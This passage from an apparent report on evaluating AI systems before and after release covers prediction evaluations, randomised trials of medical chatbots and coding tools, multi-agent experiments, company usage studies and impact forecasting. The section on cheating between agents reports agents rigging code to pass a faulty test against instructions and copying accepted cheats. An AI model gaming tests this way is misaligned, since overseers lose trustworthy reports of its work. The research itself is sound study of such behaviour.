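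Chan treats an accuracy near 50% as a sign of poor understanding, but a higher score doesn't necessarily show good understanding. If the model succeeds at 90% of the tasks, a developer can score 90% by predicting success every time. Chan also suggests a better standard, which is to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size. OpenAI's study has a similar baseline, the forecast that rates won't change from the previous model's, which anyone who knew those rates could have made. OpenAI's simulation used far more information but didn't beat that forecast on average for GPT-5.4.

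Passing would also be weaker evidence than failing, because a developer may predict test results very well when all the tests resemble one another, yet fail to predict how the model behaves with users. OpenAI's fifth step is more demanding because it checks the forecasts against real conversations. But those results arrive only after release, whereas a regulator could use Chan's version to decide whether to allow the release.

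Chan isn't sure that prediction evaluations are worth the effort. A developer that doubts its tests could run more of them, and if the model passes, it may not matter that nobody predicted each result. Everyone may also predict badly, and then the scores would not help a regulator tell a careful developer from a careless one. Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, but if regulators penalise only underestimates, developers will learn to exaggerate. Chan suggests that regulators could also grade the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalise developers that consistently overestimate. He recommends that developers start with low-stakes trials on their own models, which would show how well anyone can make such predictions before regulators rely on them.

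## Controlled experiments with people and groups of agents

The tests described so far give a model fixed messages and grade its replies. Researchers can run a controlled experiment to learn what happens once people or other AI agents respond. They randomly choose who gets the model, or which version of a situation an agent faces, and compare the results. A difference too large to be chance must come from what they varied.

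### Medical advice with and without the patient

In 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, published a trial of chatbots as medical advisers for the general public. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written accounts of a patient's symptoms and circumstances, drawn from ten that doctors had prepared. Each participant had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024), and the control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

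The models did well when they received the complete account in a single message. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) report 95% accuracy for the condition and 56% for the course of action. People who used the same models scored 34% and 44%, no better than the control group, which named a relevant condition more often than they did.

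The drop from 95% to 34% is in naming the condition, but a woman with a tight chest can reach hospital in time without knowing what is wrong with her. The models alone chose the wrong course of action nearly half the time, and accuracy was another 12 percentage points lower when people used them. The participants were also only playing patients. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or might panic and leave out more.

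Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants and their results varied less, so they didn't predict the failures that occurred with people. A language model given a list of symptoms tends to report them clearly and to take in all of a long answer. The human participants left out important details and often didn't adopt the chatbot's correct suggestions. Deployment simulation captures what people leave out of their messages, but not how they respond to the advice.

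### What a benchmark takes for granted

Raman and colleagues argue that benchmarks could still help predict real results if their designers stated their assumptions about users and somebody checked those assumptions. Using the Oxford trial, they dropped one assumption at a time to estimate how much each mattered.

| What the researchers graded | Correct condition | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
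| The model's answer to a doctor's full account, in one message | 95% | |
| The model's answer to a participant's own words, in one message | 83% | 12 |
| The model's answers in a conversation with a participant | 64% | 19 |
| The participant's own answer after the conversation | 34% | 30 |

If $R_B$ is performance on the benchmark and $R_D$ is performance in real use, they write the gap as a sum of contributions $\Gamma_a$, one for each assumption $a$:

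$$R_D - R_B = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

Here the gap is −61 points. Of this, −12 and −19 come from what Raman and colleagues call task assumptions, which concern the conversations themselves. Researchers could have found those 31 points with a benchmark that used patients' own messages and several turns. The other −30 comes from outcome assumptions, which concern what people do with the answers and can't be tested with conversations alone.

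These figures come from a single trial, and the split between the first two steps depends on which assumption the researchers drop first. Raman and colleagues offer the calculation as a way to decide what to test next, not as a general estimate.

They propose that every benchmark should come with a "BenchmarkCard" that answers questions such as who wrote the examples, whether they contain all the necessary information, and whether the benchmark treats the model's answer as the final decision. A hospital could compare these answers with its own circumstances. It would then collect some real messages, retest the model on them, and run experiments with people only for the outcome assumptions that seem most important. The hospital could also make an assumption true, for example by sending patients a reminder to follow the chatbot's recommendation. (This would help only if the recommendation were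 good.)

A card would also record what the benchmark measures. Raman and colleagues describe another study by Jason Abaluck and colleagues, in which health workers used a language model while deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers rated the notes they wrote with the model's help more favourably, but they didn't get better at testing the patients who needed it. A prediction of better care based on those ratings would have been wrong.

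This is a good argument against concluding from the Oxford trial that benchmarks are useless, since much of the evaluation gap could be found in the participants' messages. But nobody has yet tested whether the cards improve decisions. They also cover only assumptions that somebody has thought to write down, and knowing that an assumption is false doesn't show how much difference it makes.

### How forecasters misjudged programming tools

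METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied whether AI tools save programmers time. In its first trial, METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, METR then allowed or forbade AI at random, with equal odds. Because the programmers defined the tasks before knowing which ones would allow AI, they couldn't make it look more productive by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

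| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| The programmers, beforehand | −24% |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is +2% to +39%, so the slowdown could have been very small. The average forecasts were still all well outside this range, even though the experts knew the study's design and could earn money for accurate forecasts. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they were wrong about the difference AI would make, and using it for weeks barely changed their minds.

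Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes. The programmers knew their projects very well and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The researchers warned that the result might not apply to smaller or unfamiliar projects, or to better tools. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old.

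The slowdown finding was soon out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these figures unreliable, mainly because, as AI tools spread, more programmers refused to join a study that would make them do some of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones that AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was likely larger.

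In a May 2026 survey (METR 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. This estimate may be too high, because the programmers in the first trial had also believed that AI was speeding them up. METR's staff, who probably had that finding in mind, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published on 30 November, gave every participant an AI model, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The study covered only one task, and it compared the two models with each other, not with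 working without AI.

These studies give release planners two reasons for caution. Experts can get even the direction of an effect wrong, and a careful measurement may describe tools that people no longer use. Even much better forecasts of trial results would not solve the second problem.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in groups, where they read and build on each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments to see whether cheating spreads in such groups. Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests for its code. One test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test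 pass anyway, for example by writing code that deliberately returned the wrong answer.

A model called gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put copies of it into teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected depending on whether the code passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

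In further experiments, Vaid gave agents prepared records and changed one feature at a time. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents can also learn to cheat from rejected attempts. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

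A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before the cheat had been accepted. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% cheated when it was labelled as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with one planted cheater and no labels. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12% by the end. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. How far cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the task, and an average over many tasks might hide this.

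Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In another study that Vaid cites, however, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the result doesn't extend to all Claude models. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna.

A developer that tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have missed most of this cheating, but testers don't need a large team of agents to find it. When single agents read one extra sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. In many of Vaid's experiments, the "teammates" were only entries in a file. Once testers know that agents imitate accepted work, they can easily check for it by showing one agent a prepared record. A BenchmarkCard could state that the test assumes an agent works alone,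 just as it could state that doctors wrote the questions.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running the same model (a project manager and eight programmers). In one task, the single agent and the team each had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No software could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95%, at $4,000 each, would cost an average of $1,080 per patient before counting anyone else. The agents therefore had to decide how to trade missed cases against cost.

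The other main task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles. The agents again had two goals they couldn't both meet, avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The researchers typically ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times per task. The table shows how many percentage points the team's safety score fell below the single agent's.

| Claude model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
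|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore could not have used the single agent's score, or its teams' results on the other task, to estimate how safe its teams' software would be. Software that treats fewer patients also costs less, so the gaps don't simply mean that the teams did worse work. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard, which seems reasonable when a missed case is fatal.

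The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in the Mythos Preview teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished software on real data. They also noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed. Across all five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the team. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the gap was only 4 points. For the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of it. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence that the gaps exist.

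Some remedies, such as having the agents review each other's work or giving them a group chat, didn't work reliably. It worked better to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a document of safety requirements. This combination brought most teams close to the single agent's level, although the Opus 4.6 team still fell 8 points short on the news task. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

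### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but draw on the same resource. In one of its four simulated settings, urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic. An agent succeeds if it books its patient before a deadline and finds a new time for whoever loses their appointment. The researchers compared one coordinator that handled every patient with teams of 17 to 52 agents that each served one patient and could message the others. They ran 77 scenarios across the four settings, using up to five models.

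When patients gave the relevant facts over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 92.6% of the time as a coordinator and 56.9% as a team. When they gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 96.8% and 92.8%. Across the clinic scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other (81.0%) than when they could (69.5%), though they could read shared notes about the patients in both cases.

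In another setting, researchers' agents shared a limited budget for using an AI service. Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator, 30% as a team whose members could communicate, and 7% as a team whose members couldn't. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four members to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

Some failures had more ordinary causes, such as late messages and unclear instructions. When agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request but often hadn't received it in time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed attempts, 46% succeeded without any change, and 73% succeeded with a rule that agents must read their messages before ordering. A developer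 could add this rule without retraining the model. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

The researchers chose requests that a single agent could easily handle, so testing one agent with one user would have revealed few problems. The developer of a personal assistant can test groups of its own agents, but it doesn't control the clinic's software or the agents that rival companies supply to other patients, and it may not be able to appoint a coordinator.

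In the earlier formula $N \cdot p \cdot q$, the failure rate $p$ didn't depend on the number of users $N$. But $p$ may rise with $N$ if agents interfere with each other, and then doubling the number of users would more than double the expected harm. Developers would underestimate this problem from a small staged release, because early users' agents would rarely meet.

### Slow changes and whole markets

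Most of these experiments measured what happened within a single task or conversation, which is too short to reveal a gradual loss of skill. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) use the term "temporal collapse" for mistaking short-term success with AI for lasting ability. They propose measuring how people's abilities change over time, including how well they do without the AI after a period of using it.

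METR's experience suggests that a two-year trial would be difficult to run. The model would be out of date before the trial ended, and many people in the control group might refuse to go without AI for that long. Researchers could still learn whether skills fade, but they would have to assume that newer models affect skills in much the same way.

Effects on a whole market are even harder to detect by randomly assigning individuals, because they reach the control group too. If half the people in a town got a medical chatbot and made fewer unnecessary visits to the emergency department, waiting times would fall for everyone, and comparing the two halves would miss this benefit. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning whole towns instead. But this doesn't work for a national labour market, because there is only one, and workers and employers in different towns affect each other.

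Even an accurate estimate of the time saved on each task may not predict what a company produces. For example, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that coding agents made programmers more productive but that reviewing the extra code became a bottleneck.

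## Records of what people do with released systems

After releasing a model, a company that hosts it can see what users choose to do with it by studying production traffic, meaning the real conversations and tasks that the model handles. In a controlled experiment, the researchers choose the uses. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published large studies of production traffic.

### How companies classify private conversations

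For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. The researchers, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, never read the messages. An automated filter removed personal details, then a small language model, GPT-5-mini, classified each message. Its input also included up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own.

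The model sorted messages into 24 categories, such as translation or how-to advice, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. It also labeled whether each message was probably part of someone's paid work. To check the labels, the researchers compared the model's labels with people's labels on WildChat, the public collection of conversations, and the two correlated highly. But both sets of labels were guesses about what the user wanted, since a request to make an email more polite could come from an office worker or from a tenant writing to a landlord.

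Like the conversations in OpenAI's deployment simulations, the sample leaves out business customers and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. The remaining users consented only by not opting out. The sample also leaves out education customers, people who weren't logged in, anyone who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Most of these exclusions are reasonable, and several protect privacy. But they remove teenagers, conversations that people deleted out of embarrassment, and people banned for misuse, all of which matter a great deal for assessing risk.

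Anthropic publishes a similar study, the Economic Index, about its assistant Claude. Claude sorts anonymised transcripts by answering set questions about them, as Anthropic (2026) explained in the January edition. The March edition covered one week in February and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, drew on a million conversations. For the newest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) sampled continuously, which shows how use changes from hour to hour. It also added a classifier that sorts Claude's output into more than 30 kinds, such as explanations, documents and recipes.

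Anthropic changed its methods because many Claude sessions are now long tasks that an agent carries out, and chat transcripts don't fully capture them. The change was sensible, but it makes the editions harder to compare. If a share rises between March and June, the cause may be a change in what users do or in how Anthropic counts.

### Intended and actual use

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview". It invited feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses, and the sample conversations in its announcement included fixing code, explaining a theorem and writing a note to a neighbour. When Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, it listed summarising, search, creative writing, answering questions and coding. These descriptions are so broad that almost any later use fits them. Comparing them with actual use is more informative about how common each use is, which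 neither company forecast in its announcement.

By July 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The table shows how the mix of their messages changed over a year, according to Chatterji and colleagues.

| Topic | Share of messages, July 2024 | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
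| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |
| Making or analysing images and other media | 2% | 7% |

Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages over the whole period. Chatterji and colleagues contrast this with an earlier Anthropic study, in which it made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. The gap is partly due to the Anthropic study counting only conversations that might involve a job, but Chatterji and colleagues think the two products also attracted different kinds of user. People ended up using two chatbots with similar launch descriptions for quite different work, as Ihde's account of the designer fallacy would suggest.

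The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work also rose, from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. The share changed mainly because existing users changed what they did, rather than because new users were different. People also sent more messages the longer they had been using ChatGPT, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute partly to better models and partly to users slowly discovering new uses for abilities the models already had. A developer that studies its first users for three months therefore can't assume that even those users will behave the same way a year later.

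New features can change the mix much faster. The share of messages about images and other media jumped in April 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT better image generation. The share then fell, but stayed well above its earlier level. OpenAI could presumably have predicted the jump, but not as easily how much of it would last.

Some kinds of use vary regularly with the time of day, week or year. Anthropic found that personal conversations made up around 35% of Claude chats on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people used it less for business letters and slide decks and more for emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for advice about sleep peaked at around 5 a.m. On the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in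 May. A developer that has these records can prepare for next year's tax season.

People find other uses even for a product with a narrower purpose. Anthropic built Claude Code for programmers, but some people write blog posts with it, and they supervise it much less than people who write them in chat. The median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. A developer that tested blog writing only in the chat product would probably overestimate how often people catch mistakes before publication.

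### Companionship and personal advice

In 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The organisation Young Life found a similar share of companion users in a separate survey of 11 countries. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) adds that most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

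Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play. These low shares may be compatible with the survey figures, because the surveys count people while the usage study counts messages. If a third of users each devoted 6% of their messages to companionship, and everyone sent the same number of messages, companionship would make up only 2% of all messages. The surveys also include people under 18 and users of other apps. In addition, someone who chats about a football match every evening because they are lonely may consider the chatbot a companion, while a classifier would label the conversation as information.

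ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% of them would be about 50 million a day. A developer that looked only at percentages might give the subject too little attention.

People had foreseen for decades that users would turn to chatbots for companionship. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was dismayed to find users confiding in ELIZA, a very simple program that imitated a therapist. The app Replika has offered AI companionship as its main product since 2017. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI warned that users might form social relationships with the model, which could help lonely people but might also harm healthy relationships. Companionship was therefore an emergent use of ChatGPT only in the weak sense that OpenAI hadn't designed the first version for it, though the company had plenty of reason to expect it.

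OpenAI warned of a kind of effect without estimating its size, so nobody can say whether a third of young people is more or less than it expected. It also said the consequences could be good or bad, and the survey can't show which are more common. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. But loneliness may lead people to AI, AI may make them lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both. Gallup's researchers say their findings can't distinguish these explanations. To do so, they would need a comparison group of similar young people without AI companions, ideally chosen at random.

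The averages also hide large differences between countries. Almost half of the Australians who had AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so most had human company in addition to AI. The risk may fall mainly on the remaining few, whose experience would barely affect an average. Some consequences can also go unnoticed until the developer changes something, as with users' attachment to a model that OpenAI withdrew.

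Personal advice is the less surprising of the two uses, because people were already asking search engines about their health, money and relationships. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot tailors its answer to the person and can keep the conversation going. Anthropic classified 11% of Claude's outputs as guidance, and more than 80% of the conversations that produced this guidance as personal.

### Solving historical ciphers

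In autumn 2026, people with little training in codebreaking began to solve historical ciphers with general-purpose models. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity firm, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The work took six hours, and Church needed to know "very little" about codebreaking or the period. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that he gave the model a single blurry scan, and that it both transcribed the symbols and broke the code, which different specialists usually do.

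Church spent some evenings going over the solution and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo to verify it. Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. In mid-October he said that people had used AI to crack most of them in about a month.

Several people had expected AI to be useful for breaking ciphers, and researchers were already developing specialised models to do it. The case study *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* tested ChatGPT, using GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, on old encrypted postcards, most of which had simple ciphers. An experimenter writing for Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, had spent months trying to get frontier models to solve an important unsolved cipher. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to produce a solution that the experimenter could verify.

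The timing seems to have been what surprised people. In October 2025, Tomokiyo was still adding letters to his list and asking readers of his blog, Cryptiana, for help with them. Hiru News quotes the researcher Waldispühl, who had worked on a letter from the Thirty Years' War that used up to eight symbols for E. She had alternated between a computer program and her own knowledge of old German, and thought that "maybe at some point" AI could do such work independently. These are only two people's expectations, but both were well placed to judge.

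Progress on ciphers looks sudden because a model that has worked out half of a code may still produce nothing readable, so its attempt counts as a failure. Marking benchmark answers right or wrong hides gradual improvement in the same way. A slightly better model may then solve many ciphers at once, which would explain why months of failed attempts were a poor guide to what the next model could do.

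A developer could have discovered the ability before release by giving its model Tomokiyo's public list. The ciphers have no answer key, but a long message that becomes coherent French is strong evidence of a correct solution, and an expert can check the rest. Some ciphers are too short or vague for this, so the Vals AI experimenter told the model to avoid any that could support many plausible answers. The test would have required few resources, but somebody at the company would have had to think of it, and there are thousands of equally specialised hobbies and professions.

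OpenAI's usage statistics would almost certainly not have shown this use either. ChatGPT handled about 600 billion messages over the period that Chatterji and colleagues studied, so their sample contained roughly one message in every 500,000. If users had sent a thousand messages about historical ciphers, the chance that the sample included any of them would be about one in 500. The classifier also had no category for codebreaking, so it would have had to label such a message as translation, image analysis or mathematical calculation, where it would look like an ordinary request. People learned about the solutions because users announced them and an expert kept a list.

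The known consequences are mostly small and personal. One codebreaker told Tomokiyo, "I feel useless", and Tomokiyo had mixed feelings about seeing such difficult problems solved so easily. Historians gain some new sources, although Church thinks many of these ciphers had gone unsolved because historians had more important things to do. Projects that historians planned from the start may matter more to them. At Notre-Dame in Paris, for example, researchers trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 pages of medieval records, a job that would have taken several decades by hand.

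### More code, but not as many more programs

An effect can shrink from one level to the next. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 on research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

By the highest figure, coding activity grew to 2.8 times its earlier level and releases to 1.3 times, so each release involved more than twice as much activity as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the programs, and some may have been waiting for a colleague's review, the bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found inside firms. People also have limited time to try new programs, so demand doesn't grow as much as supply.

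A company that hosts a coding model can see the activity in its own traffic. If it treated the 180% as an estimate of how much more software people would get, it would be wrong by a factor of six even about releases. The number of downloads comes closer to measuring benefit to other people than the amount of code does, but it is also imperfect, because a program that a hundred hospitals rely on may be worth more than a game that a million people download and delete.

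But effects don't always shrink. A few dozen successful attempts were enough to solve most of Tomokiyo's list, and they would hardly have changed an average over millions of conversations.

### Conversations without outcomes

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call the longer-term results of using an AI system its "second-order effects" in *Reality Check*. Records of conversations contain some clues about these effects. For example, Chatterji and colleagues had a model judge from each user's next message whether the user seemed satisfied. By July 2025, satisfied reactions were more than four times as common as dissatisfied ones. Self-expression, a topic that includes conversations about relationships, had the highest ratio, at more than seven to one.

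Satisfaction expressed in the user's next message is easy to measure but can be misleading. A student may be delighted with an essay that teaches her nothing, and the classifier would label the interaction as good. Many users also leave without reacting.

How often people use AI for a task is also a poor measure of how much the task matters to them. Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions for a study published in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

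Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who handed over whole tasks were as likely to say so as everyone else. This is mildly reassuring about the loss of skills, but Anthropic warns that people were judging themselves and could still be losing skills. The survey also had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, and its respondents were unusual. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

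Outside researchers can rarely check any of this. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that outsiders usually have to send a system their own messages and examine the replies, which doesn't show what other people send. Public collections of conversations are an alternative, but, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges, they overrepresent casual use, and the companies' own publications often cover the companies' questions rather than those of outside researchers.

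Anthropic has let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude's traffic. The company collected the data, and the groups analyzed it. They could choose questions that Anthropic had not thought to ask, but they received only aggregate figures, so they couldn't learn whether a particular person went to a hospital or started a new job after a conversation.

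## Forecasts of social effects and how they turned out

Usage records exist only after a release, so a developer that wants to weigh effects on elections or jobs beforehand has to predict them. Some methods describe what could happen, while forecasts state how likely an event is and by when, so that people can check them later.

### Imagining effects in advance

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of the work's possible good and bad consequences for society. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the organisers allowed for very theoretical work. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. It listed phishing and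 fraudulent academic essays among the possible misuses more than two years before ChatGPT launched, but did not estimate how many students would cheat or when.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements and found that only 31 mentioned when an effect might occur, usually just by distinguishing immediate from long-term effects. Bias or fairness came up in 72 statements and privacy in 58, but employment in only 19, and misinformation or other effects on the media in 18. Jobs and elections later became two of the most prominent public worries about AI. The low counts are partly reasonable, since research on a topic such as faster optimisation has little direct bearing on voters.

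Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, examined 35 of the papers and suspected that many of the gaps came from "failures of imagination", a phrase from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Authors often assumed that only users had bad intentions, or thought of harm only as war or mass disaster. They also tended to overlook some people whom a system affects even though they neither build nor use it, such as a lecturer ranked on a website. In the paper's example of how far uses can drift, developers built software to judge whether product reviews were positive, and other people later used such software to predict suicidal intent.

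In 2021, NeurIPS replaced its compulsory impact statement with a checklist on which authors mark whether they discussed negative effects. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought most authors had written their statements near the end of a project, when it was too late to change the research. A developer that begins its impact assessment the week before a launch has the same problem.

Researchers can also ask the public what effects they expect. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people in the United States to think of uses for current AI and for a much more capable system five to ten years away. Each participant then chose one use and described its benefits, the harm it could do through misuse or failure, and what would happen if nobody developed it. When they described misuse, 35% mentioned social or psychological harm, such as manipulation, and 33% mentioned economic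 harm. Some raised concerns that expert lists tend to neglect, such as a loss of trust in doctors. Still, 83% of participants wanted their chosen use developed. The best predictor of this opinion was how bad they thought it would be to go without the use, a question that developers' risk assessments may omit.

Participants rated how bad each harm would be if it happened, but not how likely it was. On average, they rated physical harm from misuse at 6.7 and economic harm at 5.4. A developer can't rank risks from these ratings alone, because a moderate harm that affects millions of people may matter more than a severe one that almost never happens.

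Language models can list potential harms very cheaply. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) tested four models on 514 descriptions of AI technologies from news articles, asking for one negative impact each time. GPT-4's answers missed two of the ten categories of harm that appeared in news coverage: AI-generated content and the safety of autonomous systems. Two models given further training on news coverage produced all ten. The two missing categories made up only about 3% of the harms in the news sample, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

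A bigger problem is that the researchers rated none of the harms the models predicted as implausible, and 99% of GPT-4's as "very plausible". A developer can't prepare for everything that sounds plausible. News coverage is also a limited standard, because it mostly reflects what people already worry about.

### What turns a list into a forecast

The statement "patients may come to rely too much on the chatbot" can never turn out to be false. To turn it into a forecast, a forecaster has to name a measurable event, a date and a probability. For example, they might give a 30% chance that calls to a clinic's phone line will fall by at least half within two years of the chatbot's release.

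One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Let $f_i$ be the probability that a forecaster gave to event $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score over $n$ forecasts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. If calls to the clinic fall by less than half, the 30% forecast scores 0.09, while a 90% forecast would score 0.81. A single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely things sometimes happen, so a fair comparison needs many questions.

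Most public warnings about AI's social effects include no probabilities, so nobody can score them this way. But readers can still check whether the warnings were right about the direction and rough size of an effect.

### Warnings about the 2024 elections

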